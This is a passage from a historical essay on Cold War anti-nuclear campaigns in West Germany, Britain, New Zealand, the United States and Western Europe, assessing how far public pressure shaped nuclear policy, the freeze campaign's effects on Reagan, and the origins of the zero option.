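The ruling blocked the campaign's most promising route, but the Social Democrats had already suffered a worse setback earlier that July, when they lost the election in North Rhine-Westphalia, the most populous state. Voters who agreed with them about nuclear weapons had evidently cared more about the economy and social policy. The party gradually withdrew from the campaign. In November 1959 it adopted the Godesberg Programme, which the University of Warwick's *Opposition to Rearmament* describes as both an attempt to become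 a broad people's party and a step towards a defence policy shared with the Christian Democrats. A referendum might have embarrassed Adenauer, but it would have been only advisory, and he had a secure majority until 1961.

### Labour tries again

The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) grew from 4,287 members in 1979 to 50,000 in 1982 and a peak of about 110,000 in 1983. It revived because NATO planned to base American cruise missiles in Britain and Margaret Thatcher's government decided to replace Polaris with the more powerful American Trident missile. The women's camp at Greenham Common became the best-known protest against the cruise missiles. Michael Foot, one of CND's founders, became Labour leader in 1980, and the party conference again adopted unilateral disarmament in 1982.

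Before the June 1983 election, Labour promised to cancel Trident, refuse cruise missiles and carry out a non-nuclear defence policy within one parliament. It also promised to include Polaris in disarmament negotiations, which is hard to reconcile with giving it up whatever their outcome. A Conservative campaign paper preserved by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation (1983) used this inconsistency against Labour. Denis Healey, deputy to the Labour leader Michael Foot, had said that Labour would not get rid of Polaris "unless the Russians cut their forces aimed at us". Days later Foot said that a vote for Labour was a vote for a Britain "without nuclear weapons".

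Labour's share of the vote fell from 36.9 per cent to 28.3 per cent. CND, which gives these figures, calls it a myth that Foot's defence policy was to blame. There were certainly other causes, including Britain's victory in the Falklands War the year before. Ipsos' *1983 and All That* cites an estimate that Labour lost nine seats and the Conservatives gained 21 because of new constituency boundaries alone, though these cannot explain the fall in Labour's share of the vote.

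The evidence that the policy hurt Labour is still fairly strong. Jones (1987) reports that defence influenced voters more than any issue except unemployment, and that the Conservatives led Labour by 54 points on whether Britain should keep nuclear arms. The Observer reported during the campaign that Labour's private polls found many traditional supporters disagreed with Foot on defence. The policy may also have hurt Labour indirectly. In 1981 a group of Labour politicians left to found the Social Democratic Party, which took votes from Labour in 1983. Rodgers was one of its founders, and many other veterans of the campaign against the Scarborough vote joined it. Unilateralism was one of several reasons they left. Labour would probably have lost in 1983 even with a different defence policy, but by less.

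Labour's refusal of American missiles was fairly popular, but the party had tied it to giving up British ones, which was unpopular. A 1984 Gallup poll reported in NZPA-AFP's *Cruise opposition up—poll* found that 53 per cent of Britons disapproved of the cruise missiles and 65 per cent did not trust the American government to consult Britain. openDemocracy's *Pro-nuclear propaganda in 1983* argues that the Conservatives were anxious about this question of American control.

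Campaigners on both sides could cite polls that supported them. In 1985 CND publicised a Gallup finding that 46 per cent of Britons opposed a defence policy relying on the possible use of nuclear weapons. Lewis, an opponent of CND, then paid Gallup to ask whether Britain should keep its nuclear weapons as long as the Soviet Union had them, and 68 per cent said yes (Lewis 1985, *CND's Tide*). Many people evidently disliked the idea of using nuclear weapons but still wanted Britain to have them. Lewis's question is closer to the choice a unilateralist government would have faced.

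Foot's successor, Neil Kinnock, kept the policy. The Los Angeles Times' *Non-Nuclear Policy Won't Hurt NATO, British Laborites Assert* reported his plans to scrap Polaris, cancel Trident and close all American nuclear bases in Britain. Labour lost again in 1987 and dropped unilateralism in 1989. Polaris stayed in service until Trident replaced it in the 1990s.

### New Zealand turns away a ship

New Zealand had no nuclear weapons to give up. Its campaigners objected first to French tests in the Pacific, which the government challenged at the International Court of Justice in 1973, and then to visits by American warships. The Disarmament and Security Centre's *Legal Challenges to Nuclear Weapons from Aotearoa/New Zealand*, a campaigners' account, credits protesters who physically resisted these visits with leading the way to the later ban. Supporters also persuaded local councils to declare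 their districts nuclear-free. According to NZHistory's *USS Buchanan refused entry to New Zealand*, nearly forty towns and boroughs had done so by the end of 1984. These declarations were symbolic, since councils could not keep warships out of harbours, but they showed national politicians how widely the idea had spread.

David Lange's Labour Party won the July 1984 election on a platform that included making New Zealand a nuclear-free zone. Te Ara, the country's official encyclopedia, says that many New Zealanders, perhaps most, wanted this and also wanted to stay in ANZUS, the security treaty with Australia and the United States. The US government would not let them have both, because it had a worldwide policy of neither confirming nor denying that a ship carried nuclear weapons, and because it feared that other allies, above all Japan, might copy a successful ban.

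In February 1985, the United States asked to send the USS *Buchanan*, a conventionally powered destroyer able to carry nuclear weapons, to New Zealand. Lange's government refused because it could not be sure the ship carried no nuclear weapons. The United States cut military ties, and New Zealand's navy lost its training with both the United States and Canada. In July, French agents sank the *Rainbow Warrior*, a Greenpeace ship, in Auckland harbour, and the attack increased public support for the antinuclear policy. The United States suspended its treaty obligations to New Zealand in 1986.

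Parliament made the ban law in June 1987. Te Papa's *June 1987* (2012) explains that the act covers nuclear-powered ships as well as nuclear-armed ones. The Heritage Foundation's *Dealing with Wayward New Zealand*, a hostile American account, complained that the policy had left ANZUS "a hollow shell" and that New Zealand was the only country to "resign" from an alliance with the United States under pressure from an antinuclear lobby. Its judgement of the policy is partisan, but critics and campaigners agree that the antinuclear movement influenced the policy.

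There is little reason to doubt accounts that credit public pressure for New Zealand's ban on visits by nuclear ships. Realists would ordinarily say that New Zealand's strategic interest was to accept an occasional port visit in order to keep a powerful protector. No budget crisis required the ban. Prime Minister David Lange's own convictions mattered, but he inherited the policy from a party and a public that already wanted it.

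### Why New Zealand and not the others?

| Country | Opinion on the demand | Supporting party in office | Already owned the weapons | Cost of agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | A fifth to a third in favour | Never while it held the policy | Yes | Loss of its own deterrent and perhaps its place in NATO |
| West Germany | Over 70 per cent in favour | No | No | A weaker defence next to the Soviet army, and a quarrel with NATO |
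| New Zealand | Widely popular | Yes, from 1984 | No | Loss of American training and protection |

The only condition that separates New Zealand from both Britain and West Germany is that a party supporting the campaign's demand controlled the government. This only partly explains the different outcome, because parties choose their policies with elections in mind. British Labour returned to power in 1964 only after Gaitskell had defeated the unilateralists, and the West German Social Democrats gave up their campaign when it failed to win them votes. New Zealand's Labour Party could take the demand into office because it was popular there.

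Kampf dem Atomtod failed even though most of the public agreed with it, so majority opinion was not enough by itself. A general election combines dozens of questions, and a government that disagrees with most voters on one of them can survive if they care more about the rest. The referendums would have separated the nuclear question from the others, which is presumably why Adenauer's government went to court to stop them.

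The security risk also differed greatly. West Germany shared a border with the Soviet bloc, while New Zealand was thousands of miles from any likely battlefield. Many New Zealanders still supported the ban after it had led the United States to suspend its treaty obligations to them. *The United States suspends ANZUS obligations to New Zealand* reports a 1991 poll in which 54 per cent preferred to let the treaty lapse rather than readmit nuclear ships. The Cold War was ending by then, though, so the treaty had also become less valuable.

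The British campaign was harder because Britain already had nuclear weapons. Many Britons saw the bomb as a guarantee of independence from the United States as well as a defence against the Soviet Union. In June 1967, when Gallup asked about giving it up and relying on the Americans, 69 per cent disapproved. The same wish for independence made people suspicious of American cruise missiles, so it helped CND oppose the missiles but made it harder to win support for giving up the British bomb. West Germany had no nuclear weapons of its own but still decided to prepare for them.

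Three countries are too few to show which of these conditions mattered most, particularly as New Zealand had all the favourable ones. Its campaigners also had the simplest request. Lange only had to refuse entry to a ship, whereas a British prime minister would have had to dismantle a submarine force and defend the decision for years.

### What the losing campaigns left behind

A campaign that fails to change a government's policy may still change a party, or train the people who run the next campaign. There is a good case that CND changed the Labour Party. It won over Labour's conference twice, and it may deserve some credit for the leadership's earlier promise to give up an independent British deterrent. But the cancellation of the Blue Streak missile could also explain that promise. An independent force would have depended on Blue Streak, which the Conservative government cancelled in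 April 1960 because it was too expensive and too vulnerable.

In West Germany the Social Democrats' withdrawal produced a new movement. Pacifists in Hamburg, disappointed with the party, copied the Aldermaston march in 1960 and attracted a few hundred people. By 1964 the Easter marches drew 100,000 across the country. *Die Anti-Atomwaffen-Proteste in der Bundesrepublik und in Großbritannien* argues that the party's campaign created the structures that made this independent movement possible, and that the marches shaped West German protest for decades. West Germany never acquired its own warheads, but the superpowers had such strong reasons to prevent it that the protesters must have contributed little to that outcome.

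The effect on British policy did not last. Jeremy Corbyn, a lifelong unilateralist and a vice-president of CND, became Labour leader in 2015 but kept the party's support for Trident. RUSI's *Forty years on from the Greenham Common protests* attributes this to fear of an electoral backlash. In a 2021 poll that RUSI cites, 22 per cent of Britons wanted complete nuclear disarmament, the same percentage that had wanted to give up the hydrogen bomb in February 1958.

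## The American nuclear freeze campaign, 1980–1984

British unilateralists never won over much more than a third of the public, partly because they wanted Britain to disarm whatever the Soviet Union did. Randall Forsberg, an American arms control analyst, designed a demand that avoided this problem. In 1979 several American peace groups were calling for a unilateral American moratorium on making and deploying nuclear weapons. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Forsberg told them that if they asked both superpowers to stop, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you".

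The freeze won wide public support but never became policy. The Reagan administration fought the campaign hard from 1982, but in the same years it also opened talks on long-range weapons, settled for fewer new missiles than it wanted and began to talk more about peace. Historians disagree about how much the campaign contributed to these changes.

### Why the demand spread

Forsberg's four-page *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*, published in April 1980, proposed a halt to new nuclear weapons and to new missiles and aircraft designed mainly to carry them. As Santese (2023) explains in *The SDI*, Forsberg reasoned that each side could already destroy the other many times over, and that new weapons able to hit the other side's missiles would only make war more likely. Reductions would follow the halt. Forsberg also argued that each side could verify a freeze on missiles and aircraft with equipment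 it already had, and more easily than it could verify the SALT agreements. That argument applies less easily to warheads, which are made indoors.

She wanted a goal that was "simple, effective and bilateral in order to involve people", according to Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable*. Hardly anyone noticed the freeze proposal until November 1980, when Randy Kehler, who had gone to prison for resisting the Vietnam draft, got it onto the ballot in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts. It won 59 per cent of the vote, and according to Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With*, it carried thirty of the thirty-three communities there that voted for Reagan.

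Activists elsewhere copied the method, and in March 1981 a conference at Georgetown University launched the Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign. The method suited New England towns especially well because they settle much of their business at open meetings. Kemper's *More Than a FREEZE* reports that by the end of 1982, 446 town meetings, 275 city governments and 12 state legislatures had passed freeze resolutions. None of these bodies had any power over nuclear weapons, but their votes showed members of Congress what their constituents thought of a freeze.

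The churches gave the campaign respectability and an existing network. In *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now*, Cortright (2022), who ran SANE in those years, counts the National Council of Churches and most of the large Protestant denominations among the campaign's supporters. The evangelist Billy Graham spoke in favour of it. Jerry Falwell's Moral Majority campaigned against it, yet Gallup found that evangelicals favoured it by more than three to one. In 1983 the American Catholic bishops published a pastoral letter that did not endorse the freeze by name but called for "immediate bilateral agreements" to halt the testing, production and deployment of new nuclear weapons.

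Until early 1982, the American press treated the movement as a minor counterpart to the European one. That spring, Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth*, which described what a nuclear war would do, became a bestseller, and people in 650 communities held talks, film showings and vigils during "Ground Zero Week". The rally in Central Park on 12 June was the largest political demonstration in US history up to then. Estimates of the crowd range from 500,000, the FBI's figure, to about a million.

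That autumn ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities voted on the freeze. Arizona was the only state to reject it. Santese reports the campaign's own count of 11.6 million votes in favor and 7.9 million against.

The vote was much closer in California, where the measure passed by 52 per cent to 48. Supporters gathered more than 700,000 signatures and spent about $2 million on advertising. In one commercial, the actors Paul Newman and Jack Lemmon threatened each other with lighted matches on a floor covered in petrol. Opponents answered with Charlton Heston, who said that nobody could verify a freeze and that the Soviet Union would not honour one.

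### What Americans were agreeing to

The freeze did better in polls than at the ballot box. Jon Peterson's *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?* (2011) cites an NBC News and Associated Press poll of April 1982 in which 74 per cent favoured a freeze by both sides. A month earlier, Newsweek had found 60 per cent in favour, although 43 per cent of respondents had not heard of the campaign. Some people evidently approved of the idea when they first heard it from a pollster.

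The campaign made politicians take a position on a nuclear freeze, which most Americans had long favoured. In June 1981 Gallup had already found 72 per cent in favour of a Soviet-American agreement to build no more nuclear weapons. Kemper cites a study of the polls by J. Michael Hogan and Ted Smith, who concluded that American opinion on nuclear weapons scarcely changed between the Second World War and the end of the 1980s.

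People supported a freeze only if it bound both sides, left the two arsenals roughly equal and could be verified by the United States. More than four in five thought the Soviet Union hostile and untrustworthy, and 82 per cent opposed disarming unilaterally. The administration directed its arguments at these conditions. Reagan said in March 1982 that a freeze would lock in a Soviet "margin of superiority", and a year later that it would leave Moscow with no incentive to negotiate seriously. The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* called it "a false answer to the very real problems of nuclear weapons". Forsberg's side replied that the two arsenals were already about equal. Reagan's point about incentives was still fair, because a government that can keep all its weapons may see little reason to give any up.

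Some of the support for the freeze had little to do with nuclear strategy. Unemployment reached 10.8 per cent at the end of 1982. Reagan had proposed to cut 83 social programmes while raising annual defence spending from $162 billion to $343 billion over five years. Jon Peterson thinks many Americans backed the freeze to show their discontent with these priorities. If he is right, the movement was likely to lose some supporters when the economy recovered, regardless of what happened to the missiles.

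### Two votes in the House

Congress took up the freeze sooner than its organisers wanted. They had planned several years of local work before seeking legislation, but Representative Edward Markey introduced a resolution in February 1982, and Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield followed on 10 March. Forsberg had called for an immediate freeze, but the senators' nonbinding resolution asked the superpowers to "decide when and how to achieve" one. She was disappointed, but the campaign could not easily disown its most powerful supporters.

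On 5 August 1982, after nine hours of debate, the House rejected the freeze by 204 votes to 202. It approved an alternative, similar to one Reagan had endorsed, in which a freeze would come only after both sides had sharply reduced their forces to equal levels, according to a Congressional Research Service brief (1982).

The November 1982 elections produced a more sympathetic House. In early May 1983, after more than forty hours of debate, the House passed a freeze resolution with 278 votes, though amendments had weakened the text. The same month it released $625 million for the MX, a missile that a freeze would have stopped. The Senate rejected the resolution that autumn.

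Activists found the two House votes of May 1983 hard to forgive. The votes make sense as electoral politics, since members could please voters by supporting a resolution that committed them to nothing and still avoid being accused of leaving the country undefended.

### What officials feared

The White House was more worried about the freeze than the resolution's weak wording would suggest. In April 1982 William Clark, then national security adviser, wrote that the freeze might be the administration's "most important national security opportunity and challenge". McFarlane, his deputy, feared that the administration would lose funding for its new weapons, and perhaps the 1984 election, because of it. He told Wittner, in the Boston Review, that he set quotas for the officials he sent out to argue against the freeze. Each had to make at least four appearances in thirty days and, in every city,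 reach a college audience, a civic group, a drive-time radio programme and another talk show. The effort lasted until about the 1983 House vote.

Maar found several memos from that spring about how to handle the movement. Red Cavaney, who worked on public liaison, thought it would be "exceedingly difficult" to neutralise the movement completely and advised against deriding people whose beliefs might have moral roots. James Cicconi, an aide to the chief of staff, wanted the administration to adopt "freeze language", arguing that it would not otherwise co-opt any significant part of the movement. Later that year, after Republicans lost Catholic votes in the midterm elections, some staff proposed using abortion to split the Catholic bishops from the liberals in the campaign.

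The Reagan Library's *Nuclear Freeze/Nuclear Policy (3)* (2021), a folder from the files of John Poindexter, another of Reagan's security aides, contains a staff strategy paper. The paper noted that forty Catholic bishops, several Vermont towns and some retired generals and admirals already sympathised with the movement, and predicted that a "witch hunt" for communists would almost certainly fail. Reagan nevertheless claimed that November that foreign agents had helped to instigate the New York rally. Clark sent him FBI testimony to support the claim, now in the Reagan Library's *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze*. The testimony said that Soviet-backed groups were involved in the planning but did not attribute the large turnout to them.

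Most of these papers are about how to persuade people. Historians who believe that the campaign also changed policy differ on how it did so. Wittner focuses mainly on Congress and the NATO allies, who could withhold money and bases. Knopf makes the narrower claim that the campaign led Reagan to negotiate earlier than he otherwise would have. Maar argues that a large domestic movement forced a reluctant administration to rethink its position on arms control.

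William Knoblauch argues that authors, film-makers, musicians and celebrities alarmed the Reagan administration's communications staff, who then pushed for milder language. Christian Peterson, reviewing Knoblauch's *Nuclear Freeze in a Cold War* (2018), finds this promising but objects that Knoblauch does not systematically explain how a public relations effort helped officials such as Shultz to get real negotiations. The activists may also have had influence only because Reagan already hated nuclear weapons.

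### Earlier talks on long-range weapons

Knopf argues that Reagan meant to finish a large round of new weapons before negotiating, and that the freeze campaign made him start negotiating sooner and sped up the administration's internal work on a proposal. This claim is the easiest to check against the dates of events.

| Date | The freeze | The strategic arms talks |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 1981 | Known mainly to peace activists | Officials recast SALT as the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START) |
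| March 1982 | Kennedy and Hatfield introduce their resolution | Officials are still working out the programme; a memo to Clark refers to the "starting START" decision |
| 9 May 1982 | Resolutions are pending in both houses | Reagan announces his proposal at Eureka College |
| June 1982 | The Central Park rally | Negotiations open in Geneva |

The first date, from the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1981–1988, Volume XI, START I*, shows that the freeze did not create the talks, since officials had begun to plan them before most politicians had heard of Forsberg. A second brief from the Congressional Research Service (1982) places the main work in the winter and spring of 1982, which does fit Knopf's account of a hurried process. Santese's finding that the Eureka speech carried out recommendations from the first meeting of the White House's anti-freeze group also fits his account.

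But Reagan was also addressing NATO governments, which wanted him to negotiate because their voters feared the new missiles. The American campaign therefore deserves only part of the credit, and it probably brought the talks forward by months rather than years.

Reagan's proposal was also far from a freeze. Each side would cut its ballistic missile warheads by at least a third, to equal levels, and keep no more than half of the remainder on land. The Soviet Union was ahead in land-based missiles, so it would have had to give up more. According to Maar, most observers thought the plan would produce a stalemate, and the journalist Strobe Talbott suggested that STALL would be a better acronym than START. The negotiations stopped in November 1983 without an agreement.

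### The MX and the price of a vote

The fight over the MX missile affected actual weapons, and the officials who lost it said the result constrained them. Shultz complained that "given the political climate" the United States could not keep pace with the Soviet Union in deploying such missiles. Frank Carlucci, later Reagan's defence secretary, said that the trouble over the MX "tended to drive the arms control process".

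Wittner writes in the Boston Review that senators would fund some of the missiles only if the administration showed a strong commitment to disarmament. McFarlane said that to get the money, "you had to have an arms control policy worthy of the name". Wittner gives this bargain as a reason the talks opened in May 1982, but that is doubtful because the refusal of MX money that Santese describes came at the end of that year. The bargain better explains the more flexible positions that American negotiators took afterwards.

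The freeze campaign's part in this is harder to judge. Cortright gives the separate Campaign to Stop the MX much of the credit for the cut from two hundred missiles to fifty. That campaign lobbied for five years and also helped defeat a plan to move the missiles around Utah and Nevada. By May 1983 the House was voting on a plan for a hundred missiles, and many members had just voted for the freeze. The freeze made voters attentive and gave legislators a reason to look for something to oppose, but opponents of the MX in particular were responsible for much of the cut.

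The bargain also helped the administration. A senator who disliked the missile but feared looking weak could vote for it and tell his constituents that he had obtained arms control in return. Without that excuse, Congress might have funded fewer than fifty missiles, or none.

### Reagan's softer language

On 17 April 1982, five weeks after the Kennedy-Hatfield resolution, Reagan told people who protested against nuclear war, "I'm with you." His staff were urging him to show that he shared the public's fear. The campaign's effect on Reagan's rhetoric is the best documented of the three effects, because his speeches match the advice. In July Terry Dolan, a conservative campaigner, complained that the peace movement had "co-opted the administration".

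Dolan exaggerated. Reagan's tone did not soften steadily. On 8 March 1983 he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in a speech to evangelicals that also attacked the freeze. "I would agree to a freeze," he told them, "if only we could freeze the Soviets' global desires." His warmer tone did not return for good until 1984.

The timing somewhat weakens Knoblauch's emphasis on culture. *Nuclear Freeze in a Cold War* connects Reagan's line that a nuclear war can never be won with the television film *The Day After*, broadcast in November 1983, but Reagan had said nearly the same thing nineteen months earlier, in April 1982. Schell's book is a more plausible influence on the first change of tone because it appeared that spring. However, the resolution in Congress appeared that spring too, and the memos Maar quotes are as much about votes and demonstrations as about books.

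### Co-optation

A sceptic can accept all three effects and still conclude that Reagan won through co-optation, adopting enough of the movement's language or programme to draw off its supporters while keeping the policy they objected to. On this view, the speeches, the talks and even the MX bargain were concessions the administration made to protect its build-up. Jon Peterson says the build-up went on "unabated", which is too strong given what happened to the MX. But the freeze campaign's whole purpose was to stop the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons, and it did not stop any of these.

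David Meyer's *A Winter of Discontent* shows that the campaign's own allies also co-opted it. Organisers needed national politicians to get the freeze onto front pages and the floor of Congress. Politicians got it there, but in what Meyer calls "a stripped-down version without the meaning the early supporters intended". Forsberg had hoped the freeze would begin a wider argument about military policy. In California, Harold Willens, a millionaire who paid for much of the campaign, worked to keep such larger questions out of it. The simplicity of the demand let it spread, but also made it easy for politicians to support the freeze without giving up any particular weapon.

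Reagan's most effective answer was to say, in March 1982, that a freeze did not go far enough and that he wanted reductions. This could reasonably appeal to people who had joined the campaign out of fear of nuclear war rather than distrust of Reagan, and its supporters had to explain why a freeze was better than reductions.

Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative on 23 March 1983, a week after the House began its debate on the freeze, and said that this missile defence might make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Santese thinks the speech could be seen as part of the administration's campaign against the freeze movement. The physicist Edward Teller had already recommended missile defence to Reagan in July 1982 as "a uniquely effective reply" to freeze supporters.

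The evidence that Reagan announced SDI to weaken the freeze campaign is still circumstantial. The announcement surprised Shultz and some of Reagan's own advisers, which would be odd if it were part of a coordinated public relations plan. Reagan also had his own reasons for wanting an alternative to deterrence. Whatever his motive, the speech hurt the campaign. Activists found it hard to organise against a research project that offered no missile to photograph or site to picket, and Reagan could now promise safety from nuclear war without trusting the Soviet Union. If the freeze helped to produce SDI, it contributed to a programme that later became a serious obstacle to arms control.

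Maar accepts much of this account but calls the campaign "the victim of its own successes" rather than a failure. The two assessments differ partly because they use different standards. The freeze achieved nothing when judged against Forsberg's text, but a fair amount when judged against what Reagan's officials wanted in 1981.

### The 1984 election

All the main Democratic presidential candidates in 1984 endorsed the freeze, and the party put it in its platform. Richard Wirthlin, Reagan's pollster, told Wittner that fear of nuclear war remained "a huge vulnerability" for the president, and that during the summer Reagan's campaign thought the race against Walter Mondale, the Democratic nominee, was close. In November Reagan won 59 per cent of the vote and 49 states.

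The landslide does not show that Americans had turned against the freeze, because voters can agree with a party about nuclear weapons and still choose its opponent for other reasons, as the West German Social Democrats found in 1958. Mondale did not make arms control the defining issue, and his party confused the matter by backing new missiles, including the submarine-launched Trident II. The Soviet Union had also made it harder to win support for a bilateral agreement by shooting down a Korean airliner in September 1983. By the 1984 campaign, Reagan was offering talks, which Kehler took as a sign of the movement's influence. Wirthlin's testimony gives that view some support, since a campaign that considers an issue dangerous has a reason to change what its candidate says about it.

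The election ended the freeze as a national force. Its organisers had run out of money and volunteers, and Gallup, which had last asked about the freeze that September, turned to questions about SDI. The campaign later merged with SANE. After 1985 activists tried a "quick freeze", asking Congress to stop funding particular weapons activities instead of asking a president to negotiate. Cortright reports that, after several years of lobbying, both houses voted to stop funding nuclear tests.

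## European protest, the zero option and the missile deployments of 1983

While American freeze campaigners could press the Congress that paid for new missiles, West European protesters could press the governments whose consent NATO needed to base 572 of them in Europe. The protesters failed to get that consent withdrawn, and the first missiles reached West Germany on schedule in November 1983, after some of the largest demonstrations of the Cold War. But by then allied governments' fear of the protesters had helped to produce the zero option, an unusually sweeping American offer that the superpowers turned into a treaty in 1987.

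### The neutron bomb

Activists had some reason to think they could win, because President Carter had recently shelved the neutron bomb, which they opposed. The Washington Post had revealed American plans for the weapon, meant for use against Soviet tanks, in June 1977. Egon Bahr, a leading Social Democrat, attacked it in his party's newspaper. Nehring and Ziemann (2011), in *Do all paths lead to Moscow?*, trace the first large West German peace movement of the period to this episode and call it a "crucial rehearsal" for the later one.

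Carter wanted the allies to promise to accept the neutron bomb before he built it, while Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, wanted Carter to decide first. Their officials agreed that NATO would give up the bomb if the Soviet Union gave up its new SS-20 missile. Then, in the spring of 1978, Carter surprised his cabinet by declining to authorise production. Cary (2019), in *Helmut Schmidt, Euromissiles, and the Peace Movement*, regards this decision as a gift to Moscow, which came to expect more such victories from Western protest.

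The campaign against the neutron bomb was a weaker precedent than it looked, because both leaders it pressed were already reluctant to deploy the weapon. Carter had moral doubts of his own, and Schmidt's government may have been glad to see it dropped. Lutsch, in *The zero option and NATO's dual-track decision*, writes that Bonn was trying to postpone deployment indefinitely while appearing to agree to it in principle. The affair also made the next campaign harder, because it left NATO's governments badly divided and needing to show that they could agree on a nuclear weapon and then deploy it.

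### The SS-20 and the dual-track decision

The Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20 in 1976 or 1977 to replace two older types of missile. The SS-20 moved by road, which made it hard to destroy, and carried three accurate warheads. Its range of about 5,000 kilometres covered Western Europe but was too short for the superpowers to count it as intercontinental, so they had left it out of the SALT talks. By October 1983 about 250 SS-20s were aimed at Western Europe and another 175 at Asia. Historians still disagree about whether Moscow saw the missile as a routine replacement or as a means of intimidation. Andrian Danilevich, a senior Soviet general, later boasted that it had allowed the Soviet Union to "hold all of Europe hostage".

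Schmidt raised the problem in a speech in London in October 1977. The superpowers had become roughly equal in intercontinental weapons, so an American president who fired on the Soviet Union to defend Hamburg would risk losing an American city. If Soviet leaders doubted he would take that risk, they could threaten Western Europe without much fear of American retaliation. Strategists called this danger "decoupling". Schmidt also feared that a war might be fought only on German soil. At a summit in January 1979, he told Carter and the British and French leaders that the scenario for a recent NATO exercise had appalled him.

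On 12 December 1979 NATO announced its answer, the dual-track decision. It would deploy 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles from the end of 1983, and meanwhile the United States would offer to negotiate limits on such weapons. All the Pershings would go to West Germany. Britain, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands would share the cruise missiles with it, because Schmidt refused to let West Germany be the only host on the continent. The new missiles could hit Soviet territory from Western Europe. They were supposed to deter a Soviet attack on Germany, because such an attack would bring nuclear war to the Soviet Union as well.

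The SS-20 was only one reason for the decision. The United States had been developing both weapons since about 1970, and NATO had wanted to modernise its European arsenal before the SS-20 appeared. Cary gives Schmidt most of the credit for the policy, while Griffith, in *Unraveling the Gray Area Problem*, calls the Carter administration its mastermind.

Many protesters shared Schmidt's fear of a war confined to Europe but thought the missiles made one more likely, because the United States could now fight a nuclear war from European bases and spare its own territory. The Krefeld Appeal of November 1980 asked the West German government to withdraw its consent to the missiles, objecting that the country would be at the mercy of an American decision. It had gathered more than four million signatures by 1983. Becker-Schaum, Gassert and colleagues, in *The Nuclear Crisis, NATO's Double-Track Decision,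 and the Peace Movement*, note the irony that Schmidt had wanted the missiles partly to keep the Americans from deciding alone.

Reagan's officials made these fears worse. Alexander Haig, his first secretary of state, told a Senate committee in January 1981 that "there are more important things than living in peace", and West Berlin activists reversed the remark for a poster. Some specialists, including Michael Quinlan, Britain's leading nuclear strategist, did not believe that a nuclear war could be kept within Europe. If they were right, Schmidt and the protesters were both worrying about an unlikely kind of war. The disagreement between Schmidt and the protesters about how to prevent it still dominated West German politics for four years.

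### The demonstrations and the vote

Large rallies took place in all five host countries in October and November 1981. The crowd figures come from Cary, except the higher one for Bonn, which comes from Nehring and Ziemann.

| Country | Rally, autumn 1981 | First new missiles |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 250,000 to 300,000 in Bonn | November 1983 |
| Britain | About 250,000 in London | November 1983 |
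| Italy | 200,000 in Rome | November 1983 |
| Belgium | 200,000 in Brussels | March 1985 |
| Netherlands | Up to 400,000 in Amsterdam | Never |

The crowds of October 1983 were even larger. Half a million people marched in Rome, and more than a million protested across West Germany, where 200,000 formed a 108-kilometre human chain from Neu-Ulm to Stuttgart.

Nehring and Ziemann argue convincingly that the peace movement was too large and too quarrelsome for anyone to control, though supporters of the missiles often said that Moscow was behind it. Communists did help to start the Krefeld Appeal, and the Soviet bloc gave the Western movement money and practical help. But only a minority of the nearly 700 groups that backed the Bonn rally of 1981 had ties to the West German Communist Party. Some of the movement's members were Protestants who had pledged to live without weapons before NATO made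 its decision. Others were Greens who unfurled a banner in East Berlin calling for disarmament on both sides.

Polls found large majorities against deployment in every host country, but also that between 68 and 92 per cent of people there thought NATO membership essential. Voters kept electing governments that meant to accept the missiles. In West Germany the issue had helped bring down Schmidt's government, because his Social Democrats were turning against the policy he had started. His liberal coalition partners left him in September 1982, mainly over the budget, and joined the Christian Democrat Helmut Kohl. Kohl's coalition won 56 per cent of the vote in the March 1983 election. As in 1958, most voters seem to have cared more about the economy than about nuclear weapons.

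Kohl was harder to pressure than Schmidt. On his first visit to Washington as chancellor, in November 1982, he promised to take the missiles even if every other European country dropped out. Schmidt had always refused to go that far, and the promise surprised Kohl's staff. On 22 November 1983, after a 23-hour debate, the Bundestag approved the deployment. The first Pershing IIs arrived by the next day, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the missile talks in Geneva.

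The Dutch government found it harder to commit itself. In June 1984 it announced that it would accept its 48 cruise missiles only if the Soviet Union had more than 378 SS-20s on 1 November 1985. The Soviet Union exceeded that number, so the government agreed to deploy the missiles in 1988, but the INF Treaty was signed before then. Dutch protesters therefore kept the missiles out of their country by delaying their deployment.

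### Where the zero option came from

Reagan announced the zero option on 18 November 1981, twelve days before the Geneva talks opened. Three groups can claim credit for the idea.

West German politicians have the best documented claim to have originated the zero option. A proposal to cancel NATO's missiles if the Soviet Union removed its own was circulating in the Bonn ministries by September 1979. The West German and Dutch governments wanted the dual-track decision to mention this possibility explicitly, hoping to calm antinuclear feeling at home. Carter's officials refused because they feared that raising hopes of cancellation would prevent the deployment. After Reagan took office, Schmidt and his foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, tried again. Geiger writes in *Controversies Over the Double Zero Option* that they lobbied Washington, the other allies and Moscow throughout 1981 to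 "take the wind out of the peace protesters' sails". The night before Reagan's speech, Schmidt claimed on television that the Americans had adopted the idea after long talks with his government.

The zero option's advocates in the Reagan administration were Caspar Weinberger, the Secretary of Defense, and his assistant Richard Perle, often named as its author. Granieri says in *It's Only Easy in Retrospect* that the Pentagon had borrowed the idea from the Europeans. Weinberger told the National Security Council on 13 October 1981 that the government might need "a bold plan, sweeping in nature, to capture world opinion". Haig objected that nobody could negotiate on that basis and suggested aiming for "the lowest possible number" of missiles. When he conceded that zero was the ultimate goal, Weinberger replied, "then we should say so", and Reagan agreed.

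The third claim is that the zero option came from the protesters. Mary Kaldor, a British founder of European Nuclear Disarmament, has recalled that Richard Burt, a State Department official who later became ambassador in Bonn, told her that the administration got the idea from the movement's banners. The campaign was using the slogan by 1980, when it published a pamphlet entitled *No Cruise Missiles, No SS20s*, which the Wilson Center's *Whither Pax Atomica?* reproduces. But the campaign began in April 1980, seven months after the idea was circulating in Bonn. Burt's department had also argued against the zero option, so he was not the best witness to where the Pentagon had found it.

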